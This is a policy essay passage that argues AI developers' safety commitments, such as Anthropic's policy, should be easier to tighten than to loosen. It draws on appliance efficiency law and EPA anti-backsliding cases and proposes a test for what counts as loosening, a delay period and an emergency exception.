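### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

One reply is to keep the reviews but make loosening a rule harder than tightening it. American efficiency standards for appliances work this way. A 1987 law let the Department of Energy tighten the standards but not loosen them. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. Under the next president, it tried to lower the requirement to 20 percent before the stricter standard had taken effect. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't allow this.

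Air quality rules have a weaker version. When EPA replaces an ozone limit, areas that violated the old one must keep some of the pollution controls it required, known as "anti-backsliding" measures. EPA, which had to enforce these measures, also decided when Houston and Dallas could drop the ones tied to two limits it had revoked. The Sierra Club sued, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that in 2022 an appeals court transferred the case to another court without deciding whether EPA was right.

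In its policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its safety roadmap just because it can't meet them, and it promises that its filters against chemical and biological weapons will remain at least as robust as they are now. But it can weaken the policy by the same procedure it uses to strengthen it. SB 53's duty to justify material changes also applies equally in both directions.

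A stricter procedure for loosening rules would need a test for what counts as loosening, since one revision can narrow a threshold while also requiring a new report. A practical test is to apply the old and new texts to every current model and to the next one the company plans to build. If any of them would face weaker safeguards under the new text, the revision counts as loosening. Such a revision might take effect only after 90 days, an outside review and approval from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, while the company could tighten a rule the same day. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel biological weapons would probably have needed the slower procedure if the company had been planning a model that could greatly speed up a state program without replacing its specialists.

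The main drawback is that a company may promise less if it can't easily take a promise back. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy suggests that this matters, because he thinks ambitious targets helped staff build better filters when the targets were achievable. A six-month trial period could reduce the problem. During the trial, a company could withdraw a new safeguard by the ordinary procedure if it published what had gone wrong, and after that the stricter procedure would apply. The 90-day delay would also have to allow for emergencies, such as a filter that suddenly blocked doctors from getting help during an outbreak. A 30-day exception would deal with the emergency without permanently weakening the rule.
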